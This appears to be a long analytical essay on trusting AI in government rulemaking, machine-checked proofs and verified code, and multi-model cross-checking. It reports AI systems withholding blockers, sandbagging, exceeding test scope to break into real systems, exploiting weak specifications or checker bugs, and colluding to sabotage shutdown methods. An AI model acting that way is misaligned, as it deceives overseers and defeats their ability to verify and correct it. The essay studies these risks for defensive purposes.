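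In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant gave views closer to the AI's position. Most had not realized that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that the suggestions could sway even people who ignored them.

Warning participants about the bias also failed to stop their views from shifting, whether the researchers told them before they wrote or afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This is the most troubling result for AI-assisted adaptation, because officials in a crisis would get roughly the same kind of warning. They might hear that the model could be misaligned but keep using it because the deadline was close, and count on their own vigilance.

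The participants were not professional rule writers, though. A lawyer with 20 years in pipeline safety has firmer opinions about pipelines than most people have about standardized testing, and follows other people's instructions when writing. The surveys also came right after the writing, so they can't show how long the change lasted. And each participant worked alone, while many people work on a regulation. The experiments are good evidence that people miss bias in AI suggestions, but weaker evidence about how much of that bias would remain in a final rule.

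In the Cornell study, the same biased suggestions influenced people less when they read them as fixed text than when the suggestions appeared as they wrote. Part of the effect seems to come from people building the AI's viewpoint into their own sentences. If that holds for officials, DOT's proofreaders might keep their own views better than colleagues who write alongside Gemini. But the proofreaders start with a draft that is already slanted, and they do less of the reasoning. In the skill trials, doing the reasoning was what kept people capable. It is probably safest for officials to decide what the rule should do, and write down why, before they open the assistant.

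### One model drafting for many agencies

Human drafters and lobbyists slant texts too. Companies send agencies proposed wording, officials have political bosses, and Skerry writes that corporations already have an outsized role in the comment process. Ascher points out that senior officials have always had to rely on fallible subordinates, and that the usual remedy is careful instructions and attentive review. On this view, a model is another biased drafter, and it probably slants texts less persistently than an oil company does.

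The comparison with human drafters is fair for a single document, but it is weaker when the same model works for the whole government, because different people have different biases. A trade association and an environmental group push in opposite directions, and each has a reason to expose the other's bias. People can also find out who pays a lobbyist.

Agencies have begun to share tools. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, promoted using AI to draft the paperwork for eliminating half of all federal regulations. DOGE associates at the housing department built SweetREX, a tool for finding rules to cut, and planned to offer it to other agencies. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also uses it. Skerry writes that the government has revealed little about how SweetREX works.

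When many drafters use the same AI model, its bias affects all their drafts. Suppose someone could score each draft on how far it favours the companies it regulates, and that scores normally vary by about 10 points for innocent reasons. If the model added 3 points to every draft, the shift would be too small to detect in any one of them. Across 100 drafts, however, the average would vary by only about one point by chance, so a 3-point shift would stand out. Human drafters' biases would mostly cancel out if they were independent and pointed in different directions. A shared model therefore skews policy as a whole more than such drafters would, but an auditor could detect the bias by comparing many drafts.

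The auditor would need something to compare the drafts with, such as rules people wrote without AI, and would need to know what each official had asked the model to do. DOT's policy makes the second part difficult because the department will automatically delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must move official records into a separate system before then, but any prompt they don't recognise as a record will be lost.

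Knowing how the developer trained the model would also help, but agencies are badly placed to find out. They often buy AI under Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules, which is meant for ordinary commercial products. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that these terms are a poor basis for demanding a model's weights, training data or audit logs. Yet Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* explains that courts expect agencies to disclose the data and assumptions behind a rule and to explain any computer model they relied on. It is less clear whether that duty covers every use of a chatbot. Governing for Impact tried to find out by filing a comment on a proposed rule, asking which AI product the agency had used, with what prompts, and how staff had checked the results.

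One advantage a model has over a lobbyist is that people can experiment on it. Before relying on Gemini, an agency could have it draft the same rule 50 times for a fictional industry and 50 times for a real one with powerful companies, and compare how strict the drafts were. A misaligned model might recognise the test, but the comparison would still reveal many biases that the developer never intended.

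If the government had to withdraw Gemini, the rules already in force would stay in force. The agency would still have to defend them in court, perhaps two years later, and amend them when circumstances changed. To do either, it would need to know why each clause is there. Officials who chose a clause can explain it, but if Gemini chose it, the prompts are lost and the lawyer who approved it has left, the agency's only explanation is the preamble, which Gemini also wrote.

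## Proofs and code that a machine can check

A program can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, but not whether a transport department's draft rule is wise. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so proofs are the strongest example of checkable output. Developers can use the same method on software, by proving that a program meets its requirements on every possible input. If such proofs became easy to produce, that would support Buterin's forecast that attackers will find few flaws in critical systems.

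### From a statement to a checked proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. There are so many steps that the checking usually requires a computer. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

Proving in Lean that the square of an even number is even takes three steps. The first is to write the claim in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition: for every whole number *n*, if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*, then *n* × *n* = *m* + *m* for some whole number *m*. The second is to write the proof, which chooses *m* = *k* × *n* and uses the fact that (*k* + *k*) × *n* = *k* × *n* + *k* × *n*. A person or an AI model writes roughly that much, and one part of Lean fills in the details until every step applies a single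 rule of logic or an earlier theorem. In the third step, a small program called the kernel checks the completed proof and accepts it only if every step follows and the last one reaches the original statement.

If the part that fills in the details makes a mistake, or a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel should reject the result. People therefore need to trust the kernel but not the author, however long the proof is. Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors.

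Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both proofs translated arguments that people had already written.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper, so mathematicians had nothing they could referee in the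 usual way.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

The first test was whether the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe writing the statement for Mathlib, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof that depended on its wording. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a point *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

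The second test was whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and that they had obtained the same file with the complete proof. For the third test, the community put the official statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The fourth was whether kernels accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it after 28 minutes on a large server. Another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it adds no unproved assumptions of its own. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, which a malicious author could use to tamper with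 the check, so the kernels worked from an exported file that contains only the proof and can't run anything.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. All six kernels accepted it the next day (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). At 100 lines an hour, reading the original would take a person about a century of full-time work, while the short version would take less than half a year.

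### What people still had to read and trust

People could know that the hypothesis is true without reading either version, but they had to read the statement and the definitions behind it, including Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. They also had to trust the axioms, at least one kernel, and the computers that ran it.

They also had to trust the reports of the checks, in which Claude was more involved than the word "independent" suggests. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a Claude model helped both to find the proof and to test it. There is no sign that it interfered, and other people repeated the checks. But if Claude were under suspicion, a person should type the few commands needed. The machine needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, which a university can provide more easily than an amateur can.

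Mathematicians could be certain the theorem was true well before they understood its proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The version of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions without proving any outright. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude that day, the theorem would have remained proved, but mathematicians who wanted to extend the method would have had trouble knowing where to start.

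Many theorems take far more reading to check than this one. In September an AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. To confirm that the Lean statement is the right one, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

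### AI-written programs with proofs

Verified software needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The developer then proves that the code meets it. In Dafny, a language designed for this, programmers write the specification next to the code and an automatic verifier searches for a proof, often with hints.

AI models have become good at supplying the hints. In DafnyBench, a test that removes them from working programs, the best success rate was originally about 68%. The best single model has since reached about 89%, and for about 96% of the tasks, at least one of the models tested succeeded, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Writing a whole program to a given specification is harder, and success depends on the language. On one group of tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded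 76% of the time in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the widely used language Rust. Newer models would probably do better on both.

Those tasks are self-contained, whereas most programmers repair large existing systems from vague descriptions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications and proofs for 500 problems that users had reported in open-source software, then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model resolved 85% of the problems without a specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

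Some verified code is already in everyday use. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to Lean's website, the developers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. The proofs therefore cover the model, and the developers rely on testing to check whether the code customers run matches it.

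The kernel con-leche is an even better example because AI wrote both the program and its proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche uses about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, so verified code need not be slow.

Verified programs still fail, usually at the limits of what the proof covers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified parts met unverified ones.

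*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a similar case from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written and verified their own version of zlib, a common compression library. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent attacked the program for a weekend with more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It could also crash the library through a file-reading component that nobody had verified. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either flaw. The absence of memory errors in the verified code is an impressive result for proofs, since the Brotli flaw did its damage in decompression software. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and it can be in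 an unverified component.

### When the specification asks for too little

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what people wanted. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and tests it on 3, 1, 2. The table shows how a useless program can satisfy every specification except the last.

| The specification requires | A program that would pass | Output for 3, 1, 2 |
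|---|---|---|
| A list in order | Always return an empty list | Nothing |
| A list in order, as long as the original | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, using only numbers from the original | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| A list in order, with each number as often as in the original | Only one that sorts correctly | 1, 2, 3 |

Even the last specification doesn't limit running time, so a program could satisfy it by trying every possible ordering until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orderings. At a billion a second, trying them all would take about 77 years.

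In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for simple tasks, using another team's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't specify what the result should be. Only 1.9% had a proof linked to a separate specification. The method's own example contained no such requirement, so the model wasn't cheating. In the researchers' own system, which requires the link, between 11% and 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests. Their example is a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

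An error that makes a statement too strong is less dangerous than one that makes it too weak. Xena's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, and that failure would alert people to the mistake. A statement that is too weak is easy to prove, and the proof looks like a success. A misaligned model that wrote both the specification and the program could exploit this by making the specification too weak, without submitting a single invalid proof.

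People can test a specification by giving it wrong answers. A specification for sorting should reject an empty list when the input is 3, 1, 2. Ma and colleagues automated a similar test by making small changes to a correct program, such as swapping one operator for another, and checking that the specification rejected the altered versions. This catches many weak specifications, but people still have to think of the kinds of wrong answer that matter, which requires knowing what the program is for but not how it works.

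### Whether a superhuman AI could fool the checker

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence could sabotage even tools that come with mathematical proofs, such as tools for verifying that it was keeping a deal with people. The AI would design them to exploit bugs in the proof checker, or "bugs in human minds" that would make people misunderstand what the tools did.

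The first half of the objection looked more plausible after the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two kernels had unrelated flaws. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, which contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

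Lean's developers received a report of the flaw three days after the disproof appeared and released a fix within an hour. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records another flaw from that month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The logician Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every further mistake that an OpenAI researcher found in the official kernel using an AI specialised in security. A second checker therefore helps, but it can still be insufficient when somebody designs a proof to get past both it and the kernel.

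Suppose a hostile AI has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one checker. If the flaws are independent, its chance of getting past three checkers is 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that all three share a flaw, the total is about 2.1%, and adding more checkers will hardly reduce it. Shared flaws are a realistic worry because a third checker, lean4lean, had copied the official kernel's method for the part that failed in July, including the bug.

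Verified kernels are meant to deal with this. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. A companion kernel, con-ron, uses the same method in Rust, so that a bug in one language's supporting software is unlikely to affect both. But Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. If Claude were misaligned and knew of a flaw in the official kernel, it could in principle have exploited the flaw to get an invalid proof accepted. Rechecking the proof with kernels written by people would make this much harder.

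Some tricks don't involve the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handles text that made a nonsensical proof appear with the marks of a checked one. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge released the Riemann proof, so the marks on the screen would have been poor evidence for that proof. Nanoda's check of the exported file was much better evidence, because nanoda is a separate program written in another language.

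People were behind all of these exploits. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the Lean developer writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is mildly reassuring about current models, but a superintelligence would presumably be better at hiding such an attempt.

Time also helps defenders, because an exported proof is a fixed file that anyone can check again years later with a better kernel. To go undetected, a false proof must pass every checker people ever run on it, including ones built after the AI wrote it. A public collection now has 36 Lean checkers. Rechecking protects mathematics well, but it protects a power station less well if an attacker can do irreversible damage in the week before someone finds the flaw.

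The second half of the objection, about human misunderstanding, is harder to answer. A superintelligence can't easily mislead anyone about a one-line statement that people wrote before it existed. It can much more easily mislead them about 5,600 lines of definitions that it wrote itself, especially if they also rely on it to explain those definitions. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that people can use mathematics from an AI they don't trust, but weaker evidence that they can use its software, since few useful programs have a one-line specification that experts agreed on in advance.

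### How much of adaptation fits this method

Computer security is the most suitable field for machine-checked proofs because people can state its requirements exactly, such as that a decoder never reads outside its own memory or that nobody opens a file without permission. A bank could ask for a proof that its rewritten payment program gives the same result as the old one on every input, which a million test payments can't show. Someone would first have to describe the old program's behaviour formally. Such proofs would complement reproducible bug reports, which show that a flaw exists but not that no others remain.

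Proofs about physical systems depend on assumptions that no proof checker can verify. An engineer could prove that a program closes a pipeline valve whenever the pressure reading passes a limit. The proof would assume that the sensor is accurate and the valve isn't stuck, which someone has to confirm by inspecting the equipment.

Much of the remaining work has no specification that a machine could check it against. A checker could confirm that either version of the 72-hour reporting rule is consistent with the rest of a regulation, but it couldn't determine which version the public should want. No one can write down exactly what counts as a convincing public comment or a suspicious patch of bowel. Even in software, a proof helps mainly with devising a repair, which users still have to install.

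A checker also examines only what people give it. Suppose engineers write specifications for 100 components of a power grid's control system, and a model returns valid proofs for 90 and reports that it couldn't prove the other ten. The engineers can see which proofs are missing, whereas they couldn't see what a model had left out of a list of software flaws. But the checker can't show whether the model failed to find the ten proofs or withheld them because they would hinder it. Nor can it reveal the absence of a safeguard that only the model has thought of, because no engineer will have written a specification for it.

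## Asking several models instead of one

When no machine can check an answer, the usual proposal is to ask models from different makers and investigate their disagreements. For example, an official could give the same draft rule to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and study any loophole that appears in only one model's answer. How much this helps depends on how often each model fails and whether the models fail on the same cases.

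### How far people can trust current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. If a model did, the company claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so the argument depends heavily on the first judgement being right. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

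METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. Reassurance based on limited capabilities doesn't last, since next year's models will be more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could see. The review was fairly light, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but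 did neither.

OpenAI has reported a smaller fault that is closer to withholding. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception", although the omissions could also be carelessness. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make them much rarer.

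A missing file matters little in most office work, but if a hospital asks a model to confirm that 100 backups are complete, and the model doesn't mention that it couldn't open three of them, the hospital will find out when it needs those three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic than OpenAI about the unchanged scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests partly supports him. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could also deliberately do badly on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to, though OpenAI has not reported it doing this for reasons of its own.

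Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown the same serious fault of acting outside the bounds of a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A security team that had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic to avoid this fault would have gained less than it hoped.

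OpenAI then built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Makers can apparently correct a fault once they know about it, but this doesn't help with faults nobody has noticed.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

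When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would give a third, since each question has three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, while chance would give 13%. Every pair on that leaderboard, and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm, agreed more often than expected by chance.

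Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and about seven points more often on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more. Under the researchers' statistical model for Helm, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on their errors about 74% of the time. An organisation that picks the best model from each of three companies therefore gets models with especially similar errors.

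Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. They compared some of these scores with ones people gave, and treated the difference as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The models are probably less alike than that suggests, because if the person gave a résumé an odd score, both models appear to have made the same error.

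The leaderboard figures have a similar weakness. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as the researchers point out, and two careful people might choose the same one. If a leaderboard's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer also count as sharing an error, and this will happen most often with accurate models. The measure also covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

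Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of models' answers across every question, adjusting for accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of five-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, that is 14 points above chance out of a possible 35, so their similarity is 14/35, or 0.4. The full measure does the same calculation with the probability each model gives to every option.

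The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers have no firm explanation for it.

They also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to 8,707 questions were right, without showing them the correct answers. All nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge will pass a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, another company's model. But the small model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, where it got 41% right and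 the Llama model got 51%.

All these models date from about 2024 or earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions is not much like giving advice on a new regulation. Some later evidence comes from open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a weaver. Metaphors have no right answer, so a flawed answer key can't explain the similarity. That makes the result more worrying for anyone hoping a fifth model will suggest a defence the first four missed.

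### Traits that pass between related models

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can pass on traits that the text never mentions. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When they asked this second copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

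The researchers then repeated this with a teacher they had deliberately made misaligned. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, so a person reading the training data would have seen only harmless numbers. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models (the models developers start from before specialised training). The researchers also proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any material will also move the student towards the teacher's other behaviour, or at least not away from it. This isn't guaranteed when their starting parameters differ.

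This is a good reason to get a second opinion from another company's model instead of an older or smaller model from the same company. It is also a reason to ask what a product is built on, since several companies may adapt the same open-weight model and sell it under different names. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any relationship between them.

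Traits can presumably also pass between unrelated models in a more ordinary way. If one company trains its model on another's answers, the new model may learn any slanted opinions those answers express. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against this kind of unauthorised copying in GPT-6.2, which suggests that it considers the problem real.

### What two more models add

Take the preamble with 400 claims that staff would need 100 hours to check. Suppose an agency asks a model whether the evidence supports each claim, yes or no. In 5% of cases, a shared cause, such as a misconception in everyone's training data, makes every model answer wrongly. In the remaining 95%, each model has its own independent 5% chance of being wrong. One model is then wrong in

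0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

of cases, or 9.75%. Three models are all wrong in

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.0501

of cases, or about 5.0%. If the three were fully independent and each was still wrong 9.75% of the time, they would all be wrong in 0.0975³ of cases, or about 0.09%. The shared cause makes a unanimous error about 54 times as likely. Adding more models barely helps, because even 100 models would all be wrong in the 5% of cases that the shared cause affects.

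One model gives about 39 wrong answers on the 400 claims. If staff use three models and check every claim on which the models disagree, they have about 54 claims to check, which takes 13.5 hours instead of the 100 needed to check all 400. This lets them correct about half of the first model's errors. They miss the other 20 or so because all three models give the same wrong answer.

The greater danger is overconfidence, because staff who believed the models were independent would expect a unanimous answer to be wrong about once in 800 times, when it is actually wrong about once in 17. The invented figures aren't especially pessimistic. The errors of any two models in the example have a correlation of about 0.49, which is lower than the 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found with résumés, though the comparison is rough.

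Staff can measure this kind of shared weakness by checking a random sample of the roughly 346 claims on which the models agree. Checking 40 would take ten hours and, if the reader spots every error, would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors. The agency would then know not to treat agreement as proof. A sample of that size would be much less likely to include a single claim that the models had all deliberately got wrong.

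### What different makers protect against

The clearest benefit of using several models is keeping access to AI when one becomes unavailable. Hugging Face was able to switch to GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's customers to GPT-5.5, because other companies made models they could use. It hardly matters for access whether the models make similar mistakes, as long as the same refusal or government order doesn't affect all of them. A hospital that has accounts with three American companies could still lose access to all three through a single US government order.

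Using a model from a second company also helps when only one company's models have a fault. If a GPT-6.2 model doesn't mention the three backups it couldn't open, another company's model might, but only if it checks the backups or the original log. If it reads only the first model's report, it will be missing the same information as every other reader.

Using different models could also expose one that withholds information. Suppose one of three models deliberately leaves out a valuable defence, while the other two are honest and each have a 70% chance of suggesting it. If the honest models miss it independently, at least one of them suggests it 91% of the time. If a shared blind spot makes both miss it 20% of the time, but each still suggests it 70% of the time overall, the figure falls to about 79%, which is still far better than relying on the first model alone. A model that withholds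 something is also more likely to be caught when it can't predict what the others will say, much as it would be in Davidson's comparison with a list by human experts.

Someone still has to recognise the good idea. Three models might produce 150 suggestions, and a withholding model that helps rank them could give a plausible reason to put the important one near the bottom. It is therefore safer to have people do the ranking, or at least a model that made none of the suggestions.

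Using different models can reduce accuracy. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues compared employers who all used the latest models with employers who chose among 20 models at random. The latest models made more similar choices, but employers using them were still better at hiring the strongest applicants. An agency probably shouldn't replace a good model with a poor one just for variety. It could add the weaker model as a second check if it has the staff to handle the extra false alarms.

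### When every model leaves out the same thing

The same job-market research suggests how much several models together can miss. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Between five and six employers choosing at random would exclude the same share, so by this measure the 20 models were equivalent to about six independent ones. Some of those applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, in which case the models were right to agree. But the models can also all reject an unusual applicant, or an unusual idea, for the same bad reason.

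Models can also make the same mistake because of something outside them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. All four tests came from the same outside company. Likewise, honest models from three makers may all reach the same false conclusion if they read the same altered logs.

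A second opinion is also less reliable when one company's model is far more capable than the others. In both papers, models served as judges without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to underrate models more accurate than itself, because it marks down right answers to questions it gets wrong. If one company's model is far ahead, as Kokotajlo expects in a fast race, the others may reject its best advice and miss its most sophisticated tricks. When the weaker models disagree with it, people won't know whether it is deceiving them or the weaker models aren't capable enough to judge it.

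The worst case is that the models deliberately pursue a common aim. Demski argued that the leading AIs might all leave out a defence that threatened them, and Finnveden argued that they might find it worthwhile to act together. They may not even need to communicate. If a reliable way of shutting AI systems down would leave three misaligned models worse off, each has its own reason to do poor work on developing it, and their advice would look like an honest consensus that the idea isn't promising.

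In the earlier calculation, the 5% chance of a shared failure would then rise to nearly 100%, but only for the few questions that matter to the models' aims. Leaderboard results can't reveal this pattern, because a misaligned model has little reason to fail a chemistry question on purpose. Three models could make quite different errors in chemistry but leave the same thing out of plans for controlling AI. The measurements by Kim, Goel and their colleagues are therefore better evidence about honest mistakes than about sabotage, where the overlap could be much higher or much lower.

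### People and simpler tools as second opinions

A person can be a useful check on a model even if they are less accurate, as long as the two make mistakes for different reasons. The table continues the example of the 400 claims, with a person who gets 15% of them wrong, independently of the model. The coin toss shows why both columns matter.

| Who answers | Wrong answers nobody notices | Disagreements to settle |
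|---|---|---|
| One model | 39 | 0 |
| Three models with a shared cause of error | 20 | 54 |
| Three fully independent models | Fewer than 1 | 106 |
| One model and one independent person | 6 | 87 |
| One model and a coin toss | 20 | 200 |

The person makes more mistakes than the model does, but leaves fewer than a third as many unnoticed errors as two extra models. A coin toss leaves about as few unnoticed errors as those models do, but it disagrees with half of the answers, which would give the staff too many false alarms. The main drawback of using a person is that reading all 400 claims takes 100 hours, which is the work the agency wanted to avoid. The agency would probably use people to check the claims that could do the most harm and a sample of the rest.

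The assumption of independence doesn't fully hold for people either. Models learn from human writing, so they share many human misconceptions, and a lawyer and a model may both repeat an error from the same textbook. Still, people seem to differ more than models do, at least when coming up with ideas. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who gave creative tasks to both and found that models' answers were much more alike than people's.

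The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people lose this advantage if they read the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. If five experts all prepare with the same chatbot, their views are closer to one opinion than to five. Experts also need to have kept their skills, and the colonoscopy study suggests that even long experience may not guarantee that.

Older, narrower tools, such as a fixed list of suspicious payments or a program that searches for a particular pattern, have no aims and make the same mistakes every time, so people can learn what those mistakes are. Unlike an older chatbot, they also share no training with the model they check. But each tool can do only one job, and someone has to have thought of that job.

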